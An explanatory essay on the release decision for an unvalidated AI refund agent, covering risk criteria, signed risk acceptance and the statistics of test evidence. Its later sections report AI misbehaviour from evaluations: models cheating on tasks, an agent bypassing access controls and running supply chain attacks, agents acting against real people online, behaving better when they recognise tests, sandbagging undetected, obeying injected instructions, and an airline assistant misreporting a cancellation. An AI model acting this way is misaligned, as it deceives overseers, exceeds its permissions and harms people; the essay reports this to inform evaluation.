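# Deciding whether to release an AI agent whose behaviour has not been validated: evidence, written risk acceptance and accountability

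## The decision to release an unvalidated agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human direction. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that links the model to tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. The model receives a goal, calls a tool, takes in the result and calls another, until it reaches the goal or stops. Whereas a chatbot can only explain a shop's returns policy, an agent can change something outside the conversation by looking up the order and refunding it.

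Businesses are adopting AI agents quickly, though often for only part of their work. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* cites a 2025 PwC survey of senior executives in which 79% said their companies were adopting agents and 17% said agents were fully adopted across almost all workflows. Many organisations are therefore asked to put an agent into use before anyone has shown how it will behave there. They can demand evidence first or let a named person accept the remaining risk in writing.

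A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to handle its 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent can access customer accounts and issue one refund of up to $500 per case. The project team wants to release it after 300 test cases without a severe failure, defined as an action whose harm exceeds a limit the retailer has set. Those 300 cases are equivalent to about eleven hours of live work, if requests arrive evenly around the clock. At this volume, the refund limits cap direct payments at $10 million a month, but they don't cap the harm the agent might do inside customer accounts.

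### Why agents are harder to validate than ordinary software

Validation means showing that a system behaves acceptably in its intended use and setting. Verification is narrower and means showing that a system meets its specification. The refund agent could pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose its specification contains only the two limits, $500 per refund and one refund per case. Testers can verify both, but a customer who opens three cases about the same parcel might then collect three refunds without any breach of the specification.

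Testers can verify much of a conventional refund program's behaviour because programmers wrote its rules, the same input normally gives the same output, and the branches can be listed and tried. They cannot list an agent's inputs in the same way, because customers describe their problems in their own words, over several messages, with details that may be irrelevant or untrue. The agent then takes a series of actions, each of which may look reasonable on its own even though the sequence is wrong.

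An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail it on the next run. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of them a simulated customer service desk with refunds, bookings and cancellations. They ran every task five times and set the models' randomness control to zero wherever one was available, but outcomes still varied. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low across all the models.

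The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, and many models did worse on some wordings. Most models coped better with broken tools than with rephrased requests. The most relevant result for a refund agent is that wrong charges and refunds were the most common of the customer service violations the researchers looked for. The others were unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the policy.

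That study used only 26 customer service tasks and relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest systems it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The most recent models also broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The results therefore don't predict how the retailer's agent would perform, but they are a reason to run each test more than once and in more than one wording.

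An agent's mistakes do more harm when it uses real tools, and they may not show in the conversation. In August 2026 a Delta passenger asked the airline's AI Concierge to cancel her outbound flight and keep the flight home, according to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026). The assistant confirmed that it had done so, but the refund record she posted shows that both flights were cancelled. This is one passenger's account on a travel blog, and the blog's explanation, that the assistant described the intended result without checking the actual one, is a guess. Still, a tester who read only the conversation would have marked it as a success. Tests of the refund agent have to inspect the payment records and the accounts as well as the chat.

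Delta also expanded its assistant's permissions this year, from answering questions about flights and bags to cancelling trips and offering rebooking. A good record of answering questions is little evidence that the assistant will cancel tickets correctly. View from the Wing had reported in June that 5% of app users had the assistant and that Delta planned to reach 100% the following month.

Changing the model can matter as much. The evaluation company Vals AI gave six assistants, each built on a different model, the same simulated task of recovering £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline, and told them to try everything possible. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that Grok 4.7 sent 116 messages in the first week, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. Fable 5.1 passed details of the passenger's sick mother to five organisations. Gemini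 3.8 Flash made up excuses for failing the bank's identity checks. Vals AI ran each model only once, in a single scenario, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance, and the instruction to try everything probably encouraged excess. Still, a retailer that replaces its agent's model cannot assume that the results of the earlier 300 tests apply to the new one.

### The terms of the decision

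Pre-deployment evidence covers the test results, analyses and reviews that an organisation obtains before it puts a system into use. The organisation compares this evidence with its risk criteria, which are the limits it set beforehand on acceptable risk. It uses these criteria to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after it has applied safeguards such as the $500 cap. *Acceptable Risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an acceptable level of residual risk as one within the organisation's defined appetite and tolerance, so the term has no definite meaning until the organisation sets them.

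A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues propose one for customer service, where an agent would need minimum scores for consistency and predictability before it moves from an isolated pilot into production.

The risk owner is the person who has authority to accept a risk and answers for the result. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, reprinted in the drilling industry's lexicon as IADC's *Risk Owner*, allows a "person or entity", but some practitioners insist on the stricter choice of a named individual. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro. The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. At the retailer, the owner would probably be whoever runs customer refunds. An engineer on the project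 may know the agent far better, but has no authority over the refund budget.

A documented risk acceptance is a written decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk, made by a named person with the authority to do so. IADC's *Risk Acceptance* quotes ISO as calling risk acceptance an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A manager who has seen no test results is hardly informed, and one who signs for "any errors the agent may make" has not identified a particular risk.

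### Evidence first, or an accountable signature

If the retailer's evidence doesn't meet its criteria, or nobody set the criteria in time, one view is that the agent should stay out of use until someone has shown that it behaves acceptably. One argument for this is that the customers who would be harmed, for example by refunds going astray, never agreed to take part in a trial. Another is that software repeats its mistakes at volume, so an agent that misreads the returns policy may mishandle every case, whereas a clerk who misreads it the same way mishandles only the cases at one desk.

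Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent must be more reliable when it acts without human review. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, but nobody does this for an unattended customer service agent. They conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. At 20,000 cases a month, such an agent would fail on 2,000. They compare the thresholds they want with those in aviation, where systems must meet certification requirements before entering service.

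The opposing school replies that evidence is never complete. Neither 300 tests nor 30,000 will include every customer, and some problems appear only once real customers use the system. Waiting also does harm, because customers queue for their money and clerks make mistakes too. Someone will always have to decide without knowing everything, so an accountable person should weigh what is known and sign the risk acceptance. US agencies already work this way with information systems. An official, whom NIST calls the *authorizing official*, can formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk.

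Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and runs the conversational AI company Sierra, made the commercial version of the argument at a conference in early 2025. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* reports him saying that companies must accept that an agent will sometimes do something they disagree with, and that removing all its agency defeats the purpose of using one. Taylor has an obvious interest in buyers believing this, but he has a point, since a retailer that wanted only fixed replies and rules could use ordinary software. A company that accepts some errors still has to decide how many it will tolerate and how serious they can be.

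Requiring evidence and accepting risk in writing can both go wrong. If nobody states how much evidence is enough, the requirement can become a permanent refusal. It can also encourage a focus on scores, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise their metrics without fixing the underlying failures. A signer who gets the credit for the launch while customers bear the losses risks little by signing. And when there is almost no evidence, nobody can state the residual risk, so it is unclear what the signer is accepting.

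Each school needs part of the other's method, because someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the standard, and anyone who signs has to know something about the risk. The hard case is an agent whose evidence falls short of the criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, drawn from established safety standards, in which an organisation releases a product only if its risk meets the criteria, and otherwise adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. A signature within the criteria completes that process, but one that overrides them is an exception and needs its own conditions, such as an expiry date.

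Whether to sign the risk acceptance probably also depends on the possible harm. The case for signing looks good if the agent might wrongly refund $20, because the retailer bears the loss and can absorb it. It looks weaker if the agent might show one customer's account to another, because that disclosure can't be undone.

### Accepting a risk does not reduce it

Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. Suppose the refund agent pays out wrongly in one case in 1,000 and the average wrong payment is $200. If it handles 20,000 cases a month, it will make about 20 wrong refunds, for an expected loss of $4,000. That expected loss stays the same if a manager signs a risk acceptance. Lowering the refund cap from $500 to $100 would reduce it to at most $2,000, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

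Ziosi and colleagues leave acceptance out of their mitigation measures for this reason. They use "risk mitigation" only for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, which also excludes transferring a risk to somebody else. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, includes both acceptance and transfer in its broader category of "risk treatment". Insurance is the usual form of transfer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes cover that Lloyd's of London launched in May 2025 for court claims over underperforming AI products. Such a policy may save the retailer money, but it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes the agent makes.

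A list of risks that counts both "mitigated" and "accepted" as closed can hide the difference between them. Acceptance does establish who is accountable for the risk, and under the ISO definition an accepted risk stays subject to monitoring and review. Requiring a manager's signature may also reduce the risk indirectly, if the manager refuses to sign until the team lowers the cap, but the reduction then comes from the lower cap.

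### Who decides, and between what

The developer of a model and the organisation that deploys an agent built on it make separate decisions. The developer decides whether to make the model available to many customers for many purposes. The deployer chooses the model, connects it to its own data and sets its permissions, sometimes through a vendor that sells the finished agent. If the deployer is a retailer, the developer's tests cannot cover its account system or returns policy. Jerry Caviston, who heads the software company Archive360, told ITPro that the deploying organisation must be accountable for how it uses an agent, even where the provider shares responsibility for a defect. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false statement about a refundable discount.

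Ziosi and colleagues call a deployment internal when a developer makes a system available only for its own use. They note that far less is known about how developers make these decisions than about public releases, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. The retailer could likewise give the agent to its refund clerks before it lets customers talk to it, and the clerks might catch errors. But an agent that only staff can use may still alter a customer's account, so internal deployment is not necessarily low risk.

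Whoever holds the decision has four options:

- Release the agent as proposed, with all 20,000 cases and refunds of up to $500.
- Release it with limits on users, permissions or volume while evidence comes in. The retailer might start with 500 cases a month and a $50 cap, or have a clerk approve every payment.
- Hold it for more evidence. This works only if the risk owner states which evidence is missing; otherwise the team has no way to end the hold.
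- Abandon the use, because no affordable test or safeguard would bring the risk within the criteria, or because a simple rule-based program would do the job.

A decision to release can also be reversed or reopened. Ziosi and colleagues list recall among the responses to a risk that turns out to be unacceptable. A change to the agent can reopen the decision before anything has gone wrong. If the vendor replaces the model, or the retailer raises the cap to $1,000, the 300 test results apply to an earlier system, and the risk owner has to decide again whether to release the agent.

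## Setting the standard of proof before testing

Suppose the project team runs its 300 test cases and the refund agent pays the wrong amount in two of them. Without a fixed standard, the team can report a success rate of 99.3%, argue that one of the two test customers was unrealistic and ask for release. If the retailer decided beforehand to accept fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 cases, the error rate in the test is about 67 times the limit. People who have worked on a project for months can usually find a reason to pass a disappointing result, but this is harder when the limit is already in writing.

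Testers also use the criteria to decide what to look for. With only one customer in the test database, for example, they cannot find out whether the agent discloses one customer's data to another. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such as security, performance or resilience. The paper adds that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has had enough testing, so each team uses its own judgement. A team that decides after seeing the results can stop testing as soon as they look good.

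The criteria can still change later. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between setting objectives early, as risk management standards recommend, and revising them as an AI system changes. The retailer could let the team add or tighten a criterion whenever testing reveals a new kind of failure. Loosening one should require a written reason, the risk owner's approval and a fresh set of tests.

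### Grading failures by the harm they do

The retailer can't use its definition of a severe failure until somebody lists the possible failures and sets the limit on harm. For each failure, the risk owner can ask who it would harm, whether anyone could reverse the harm and whether anyone would notice. For example, a stranger who sees another customer's address has little reason to report it.

The agent's authority matters too, since the retailer needs stronger evidence to let it pay customers itself than to let it draft refunds for a clerk. The principle of validated deployment, which now appears in guidance on managing AI agents, applies the same reasoning more widely. It holds that release criteria should match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. The deployer decides how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and also needs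 criteria for updating the agent and withdrawing it. The principle supplies no numbers, so the retailer still has to decide how much evidence each failure calls for. It might grade them like this:

| Failure | Who bears the harm | Can anyone reverse it? | Would anyone notice? | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, confusing message | Customer, slightly | Yes | Yes, the customer asks again | Ordinary test cases |
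| Wrong refund of up to $500 | Retailer | Sometimes | Only if staff compare payments with orders | An error rate from realistic cases, checked against payment records |
| Valid refund refused | Customer | Yes, if the customer complains | Often not, because some customers give up | A separate error rate from cases that deserve a refund |
| One customer's data shown to another | Customer | No | Perhaps never | A technical barrier the agent cannot override, and hostile tests of that barrier |

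Disclosure needs a different kind of evidence from the other failures, because even thousands of clean conversations would not show that it can't happen.

### Limits from other industries

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever the benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. It usually asks for little more in the broadly acceptable region. Between them is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the boundaries as one person's risk of death per year:

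- Above 1 in 1,000, the risk is unacceptable for workers.
- Above 1 in 10,000, it is unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both groups.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. It says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

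The retailer can't apply limits on the risk of death to refunds, but it can borrow two ideas from them. The first is that the limit should depend on who bears the risk. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and the retailer can likewise take more risk with its own money than with its customers' data.

An average can also hide a disaster. HSE therefore has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A refund agent that made no mistakes for eight years and then issued 200 wrong refunds in one week would have an average error rate of about 1 in 10,000. The retailer would need a second limit, on the total loss from any single cause, to rule this out.

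British safety law requires organisations to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if they already meet a set limit. Under the definition in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner of a risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations, adds that the owner should first subtract any savings the measure brings from the sacrifice. If a check costs $600 a month and prevents $400 of harm, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because $600 is not grossly more than $400. The law doesn't apply this test to refunds, but the retailer could adopt it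 for harms that fall on customers.

Aviation sets a much lower limit because a single failure can kill everyone on board. Ziosi and colleagues cite US guidance from 1988 that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. If the retailer allowed only one wrong refund in a billion cases, that would mean one mistake in about 4,000 years. This is far stricter than a $50 refund warrants, so the retailer has to grade the harm before it chooses a number.

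The medical-device standard, ISO 14971:2019, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk rather than meet numerical limits. A manufacturer must first reduce the risks of its device. If a residual risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefit outweighs it. Under the same order, the retailer could not use faster refunds to justify leaving out a cheap safeguard. Weighing benefit against risk is also easier to defend in medicine, because the patient usually bears the risk and gets the benefit. With a refund agent, much of the benefit goes to the retailer, while a disclosure harms the customer.

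### Who has to prove what

People who favour holding back an unproven agent by default argue that the organisation creating the risk should have to justify it. The organisation knows most about the agent and gains most from releasing it, while customers can neither inspect it nor refuse it. British safety law similarly places the burden on defendants. Under the *Edwards* judgment, which HSE quotes in its guidance on reasonable practicability, they must show that the sacrifice needed to avert the risk was grossly disproportionate to it. A clean record also proves little if nobody has looked hard for problems. HSE does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it allows that a persistent lack may mean something after thorough efforts to find such evidence.

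Under British law, according to HSE, whoever creates a risk is legally responsible for controlling it, but only certain activities with high potential for harm need the regulator's consent before they start. Having to justify a risk therefore does not always mean having to justify it in advance. HSE invokes the precautionary principle, which people often cite in favour of delaying an activity, only where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment.

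The other side points to the harm that delaying release can cause. Suppose the retailer's clerks issue a wrong refund in 1 case in 500, or 40 a month, and the agent would do so in 1 case in 2,000, or 10 a month. The agent would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000, but each month of delay would mean 30 more wrong refunds than if it were released. HSE gives this side some support, warning that strict limits based on individual rights can lead to decisions about worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, at disproportionate cost.

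This argument works only if somebody knows the agent's error rate. If the retailer has no good evidence that the rate is 1 in 2,000, it can't claim that waiting causes 30 wrong refunds a month. The harm from delay is a good reason to pay for more tests, or to let the agent draft refunds for clerks to approve, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

The presumption can also differ between failures. The retailer could accept weaker evidence on wrong refunds if it lowers the cap, but it should not release the agent until the team has shown that the barrier against disclosure works.

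### Comparing the agent with the clerks

An established way to set a criterion is to compare the new system with the existing process. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. For the retailer, this would mean that the agent makes no more mistakes than its clerks. The retailer would first have to measure the clerks' error rate on the same kinds of cases and with the same definition of an error, which many companies have probably never done.

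Even an accurate comparison can mislead, because it equates 40 mistakes by clerks with 40 by an agent. Clerks' mistakes are partly independent, but the agent's are correlated because every copy uses the same model and instructions.

Speed makes this worse, because at 20,000 cases a month the agent would handle about 4,700 between weekly audits. Together, the clerks handle the same number, but a clerk who notices something odd can ask a colleague or tell a manager. If the agent has no instruction to stop and no alarm to trigger, it will keep processing cases.

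An agent can also fail in ways that clerks almost never do. For example, a customer might paste in text that looks like an instruction from head office, and the agent might obey it. The clerks' record contains no such cases to use as a baseline. The comparison with clerks is therefore useful for ordinary errors that staff can count and correct, such as a refund for the wrong amount, but correlated errors and new kinds of failure need their own limits.

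The choice of baseline can also let standards slip. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers compare their systems with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps moving. If the retailer let each new version of the agent make up to 10% more errors than the last, the error rate could more than double after eight updates. A fixed limit alongside the comparison would prevent this.

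### Capability thresholds instead of risk criteria

Developers of the most advanced AI systems also set conditions in advance. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on risk management for these systems and found that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of performance that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it, such as the ability to give a certain amount of help with a cyberattack. The developer uses the capability as a proxy for the risk, without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be.

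Using capability as a proxy for risk makes some sense, because a model that can't do something dangerous can't do it by accident or for a criminal. But the likelihood of harm also depends on who uses the system, what it connects to and how well others can defend themselves, and capability thresholds often leave these out. Such thresholds also make safeguards harder to justify, because developers no longer tie them to a particular accident. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in measures of performance.

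Some developers stop a release when a risk crosses their threshold, while others add stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Under most frameworks, developers judge each risk separately, and many frameworks either omit the total risk or don't explain how developers would judge it. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

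Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often leave out safety margins, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them. A safety margin is a gap left between the measured result and the limit to allow for what the assessment may have missed. Under the code, it should cover weak tests, safeguards that fail or that users bypass, and later improvements in the model's abilities.

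A retailer could easily make the same mistake by requiring its agent to score 95% on a customer service benchmark. This is a capability threshold. It sets how well the agent must do the job, but it doesn't limit how often the agent pays the wrong person or the consequences when it does.

### Criteria for the refund agent

The retailer settles on two main criteria. The agent must issue fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 cases, and it must never disclose one customer's data to another.

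At 20,000 cases a month, the refund limit allows an average of fewer than two wrong refunds, which would cost the retailer less than $1,000 a month at the $500 cap. The retailer also has to define "wrong", which should include a refund to someone who isn't entitled to one, a refund of the wrong amount and a second refund for the same parcel, even if the customer opened a new case to get it. An agent that refused every request would meet both criteria, so the retailer also needs a limit on wrongful refusals.

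The disclosure criterion requires a rate of zero because the harm is irreversible and falls on people who get little in return. Since no test can prove that a rate is zero, the retailer should rely mainly on the system's design. HSE ranks measures that avoid a hazard above those that only reduce its risk. The software that connects the agent to the customer database could return only the logged-in customer's records, so the agent would have no other customer's data to disclose, however it behaved. The testers would need to attack this barrier and check for other routes, such as data left over from an earlier conversation.

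The refund criterion also needs a safety margin. When HSE assesses toxic substances, it applies safety factors that depend on the quality of the data, the severity of the effect and whether the data come from animals or people. Test customers also differ from real ones and are probably easier to deal with. The retailer might therefore require a rate below 1 in 20,000 in testing before it accepts that the live rate will be below 1 in 10,000. The factor of two is a guess, but the retailer can revise it once it has live results to compare with the tests.

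Huo and colleagues offer a checklist that could turn these criteria into a plan. Before release, it asks whether the organisation has:

- set up a record of each agent run, including its reasoning, tool calls and their results;
- identified the failures most likely in its own line of work;
- defined acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance;
- run complete tests in a copy of the real environment, checking the agent's actions as well as its answers;
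- decided which actions need human review and how to reverse a failed release.

They recommend basing the criteria on many runs or on the steps the agent takes. For instance, the retailer could require the agent to check for earlier refunds on the same order before every payment. A run that skipped the check would count as a failure even if the refund was correct.

The checklist is a proposal, and the organisation has to set the numbers itself. Its title describes deployment as "risk-free", which no checklist can ensure. The question of whether testing was adequate comes in the final phase, after the agent is in sustained use. The retailer should ask it before release, especially since 300 tests without a failure would be far too few to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

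## What test results can show about an agent

If the refund agent passes all 300 test cases, that is fairly good evidence that it fails no more than 1% of cases, though this limit is still high. An agent that fails a fraction p of its cases has a 1 − p chance of getting one case right and a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n independent cases right. An agent that fails 1 case in 100 would therefore pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, and a worse agent would do so less often.

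Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests the limit is 0.99%, or 199 wrong refunds in 20,000 cases, whereas the retailer's criterion allows fewer than two. If each wrong refund were at the $500 cap, 199 of them would cost almost $100,000 a month.

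The agent's error rate may be well below the 1% limit, but 300 cases are too few to show whether it is. An agent with an error rate of one in 500, the rate assumed earlier for the clerks, would pass all 300 tests 55% of the time.

Each failure in testing raises the upper limit on the agent's failure rate. The new limit is the failure rate at which the team would have only a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer.

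| Test cases | Failures | 95% upper limit | Wrong refunds in 20,000 cases at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 199 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 314 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 417 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 20 |
| 29,956 | 0 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 59,914 | 0 | 0.005% | 1 |

The retailer needs 29,956 clean tests to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. With the safety margin of two, it needs 59,914, about as many cases as the agent would handle in three months.

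Requiring a perfect record also rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 29,956 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. The retailer could instead allow one failure in about 47,400 cases, which gives the same upper limit, and this agent would pass 31% of the time. Either way, the retailer must choose the number of cases and permitted failures before testing starts.

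### What each kind of evidence supports

These calculations apply most directly to task tests, in which the agent works through ordinary cases and testers check the outcomes. Task tests can support a claim about how often the agent fails, but a simple count treats all failures alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and the worst have a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with the worst violations in 1% of tasks. The researchers keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.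 The retailer's separate criteria for wrong refunds and disclosures serve the same purpose.

Adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to make the agent fail, can show that a failure is possible and how hard it is to cause, but they don't measure how often it would happen with ordinary customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, includes 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, each using instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts matter for the refund agent too, since a fraudster who fails in one chat can open another.

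A simulation gives the agent realistic work in a copy of its intended setting. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and labelled the recorded runs for misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, Astra bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in its database. Astra also searched for login credentials more often than Sol, although it received fewer flags overall. OpenAI regards the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers' work differs.

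The retailer could replay last month's 20,000 refund requests in a copy of its payment system. If the agent handled them all correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 3 wrong refunds in 20,000. But the replayed customers couldn't respond to anything new the agent said, so the simulation would miss failures that develop over a conversation. A limited release could later add evidence from live conversations.

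Reviewing logged actions can uncover failures that nobody wrote a test for. Huo and colleagues point out that an early misunderstanding may not cause visible trouble until many steps later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI noticed this after security monitoring flagged a connection through the anonymity network Tor. AISI then scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour. Log review can't rule out failures that leave no trace in the log or that reviewers don't recognise.

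Outside evaluators have no stake in the launch, so they are less likely to explain away a bad result, but they can make mistakes too. In the AISI challenge, the evaluators turned on live internet access without telling the agents how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI reports that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause of the incident. An outside evaluator may also know little about the retailer's returns policy, so its tests can add to the retailer's own but not replace them.

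### When the assumptions fail

The limit of 199 wrong refunds holds only if the test cases resemble live ones, the results are independent, the system stays the same and the grader recognises every failure. Any of these assumptions can fail when the system is an agent.

Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes only in disputes over missing parcels, where it fails 1 case in 50. If these disputes make up 5% of live cases, it will issue 20 wrong refunds a month. But if only three of the team's 300 tests cover them, the agent has a 94% chance of a perfect score. The retailer can reduce this problem by drawing test cases at random from its records and adding extra difficult cases, provided that it reports the results for the extra cases separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that decisions to deploy an agent can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the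 choice of judge.

Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. To measure consistency, the team might run 60 cases five times each. But if all five runs of a case tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 results provide little more evidence than 60 would. If all 60 cases pass, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%, or about 970 wrong refunds a month. The same problem arises if someone writes 60 cases and has a language model reword each one four times.

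If the team changes the agent's instructions after a failure, the earlier results are for a different system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the practice of testing a program, fixing each fault and predicting the final version's reliability from the trend. They point out that the last round counts as an ordinary test of the final version only if nobody corrects the program afterwards. Once the team has finished fixing the refund agent, it needs a fresh set of test cases, preferably ones it didn't use while making the fixes. The same applies if the vendor changes the model between the test and the launch.

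The limit is also too low if the grader misses failures. If the checks catch only half of the wrong refunds, the limit after 300 apparently clean tests is about 2%, or 397 cases a month. Grading is harder when an agent can give several acceptable replies, and Huo and colleagues note that acceptability may depend on the context and the user. For the refund agent, a program can compare the amount paid with the order, but a clerk may have to decide whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

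Checking only the final result can reward an agent for breaking the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of text. Each model used shortcuts or prohibited methods in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A grader that checked only whether the model had found the string could have counted some of these runs as successes.

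### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. In 2025, evaluators reported that some models noted in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and that some behaved better when they noted this. By 2026, evaluators and developers were listing this among the limitations of their results. OpenAI now tracks *metagaming*, its term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming is not always harmful, so OpenAI separately counts cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

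In the worst case, an agent's ability to recognise tests could make most of its results worthless. If the refund agent recognised 270 of its 300 cases as tests and behaved well only for that reason, only the other 30 would be evidence of how it treats real customers. With 30 clean cases, the upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds is 9.5%, or about 1,900 a month. This is an extreme assumption, and an agent has little obvious reason to make wrong refunds only to real customers. Recognition is probably a more serious problem in tests for deception or sabotage, but the retailer can't measure how much it affects its own results by counting passes.

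Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and took some measures to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. The retailer can at least avoid obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User" or orders all placed on the same day. Replaying real requests, with realistic substitutes for personal details, is probably better than inventing requests.

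### Results depend on the configuration

In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated security test it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. AISI was looking for attacks on software outside the scope of the test, including supply chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block this kind of activity.

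The instructions and simulated replies also affected Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

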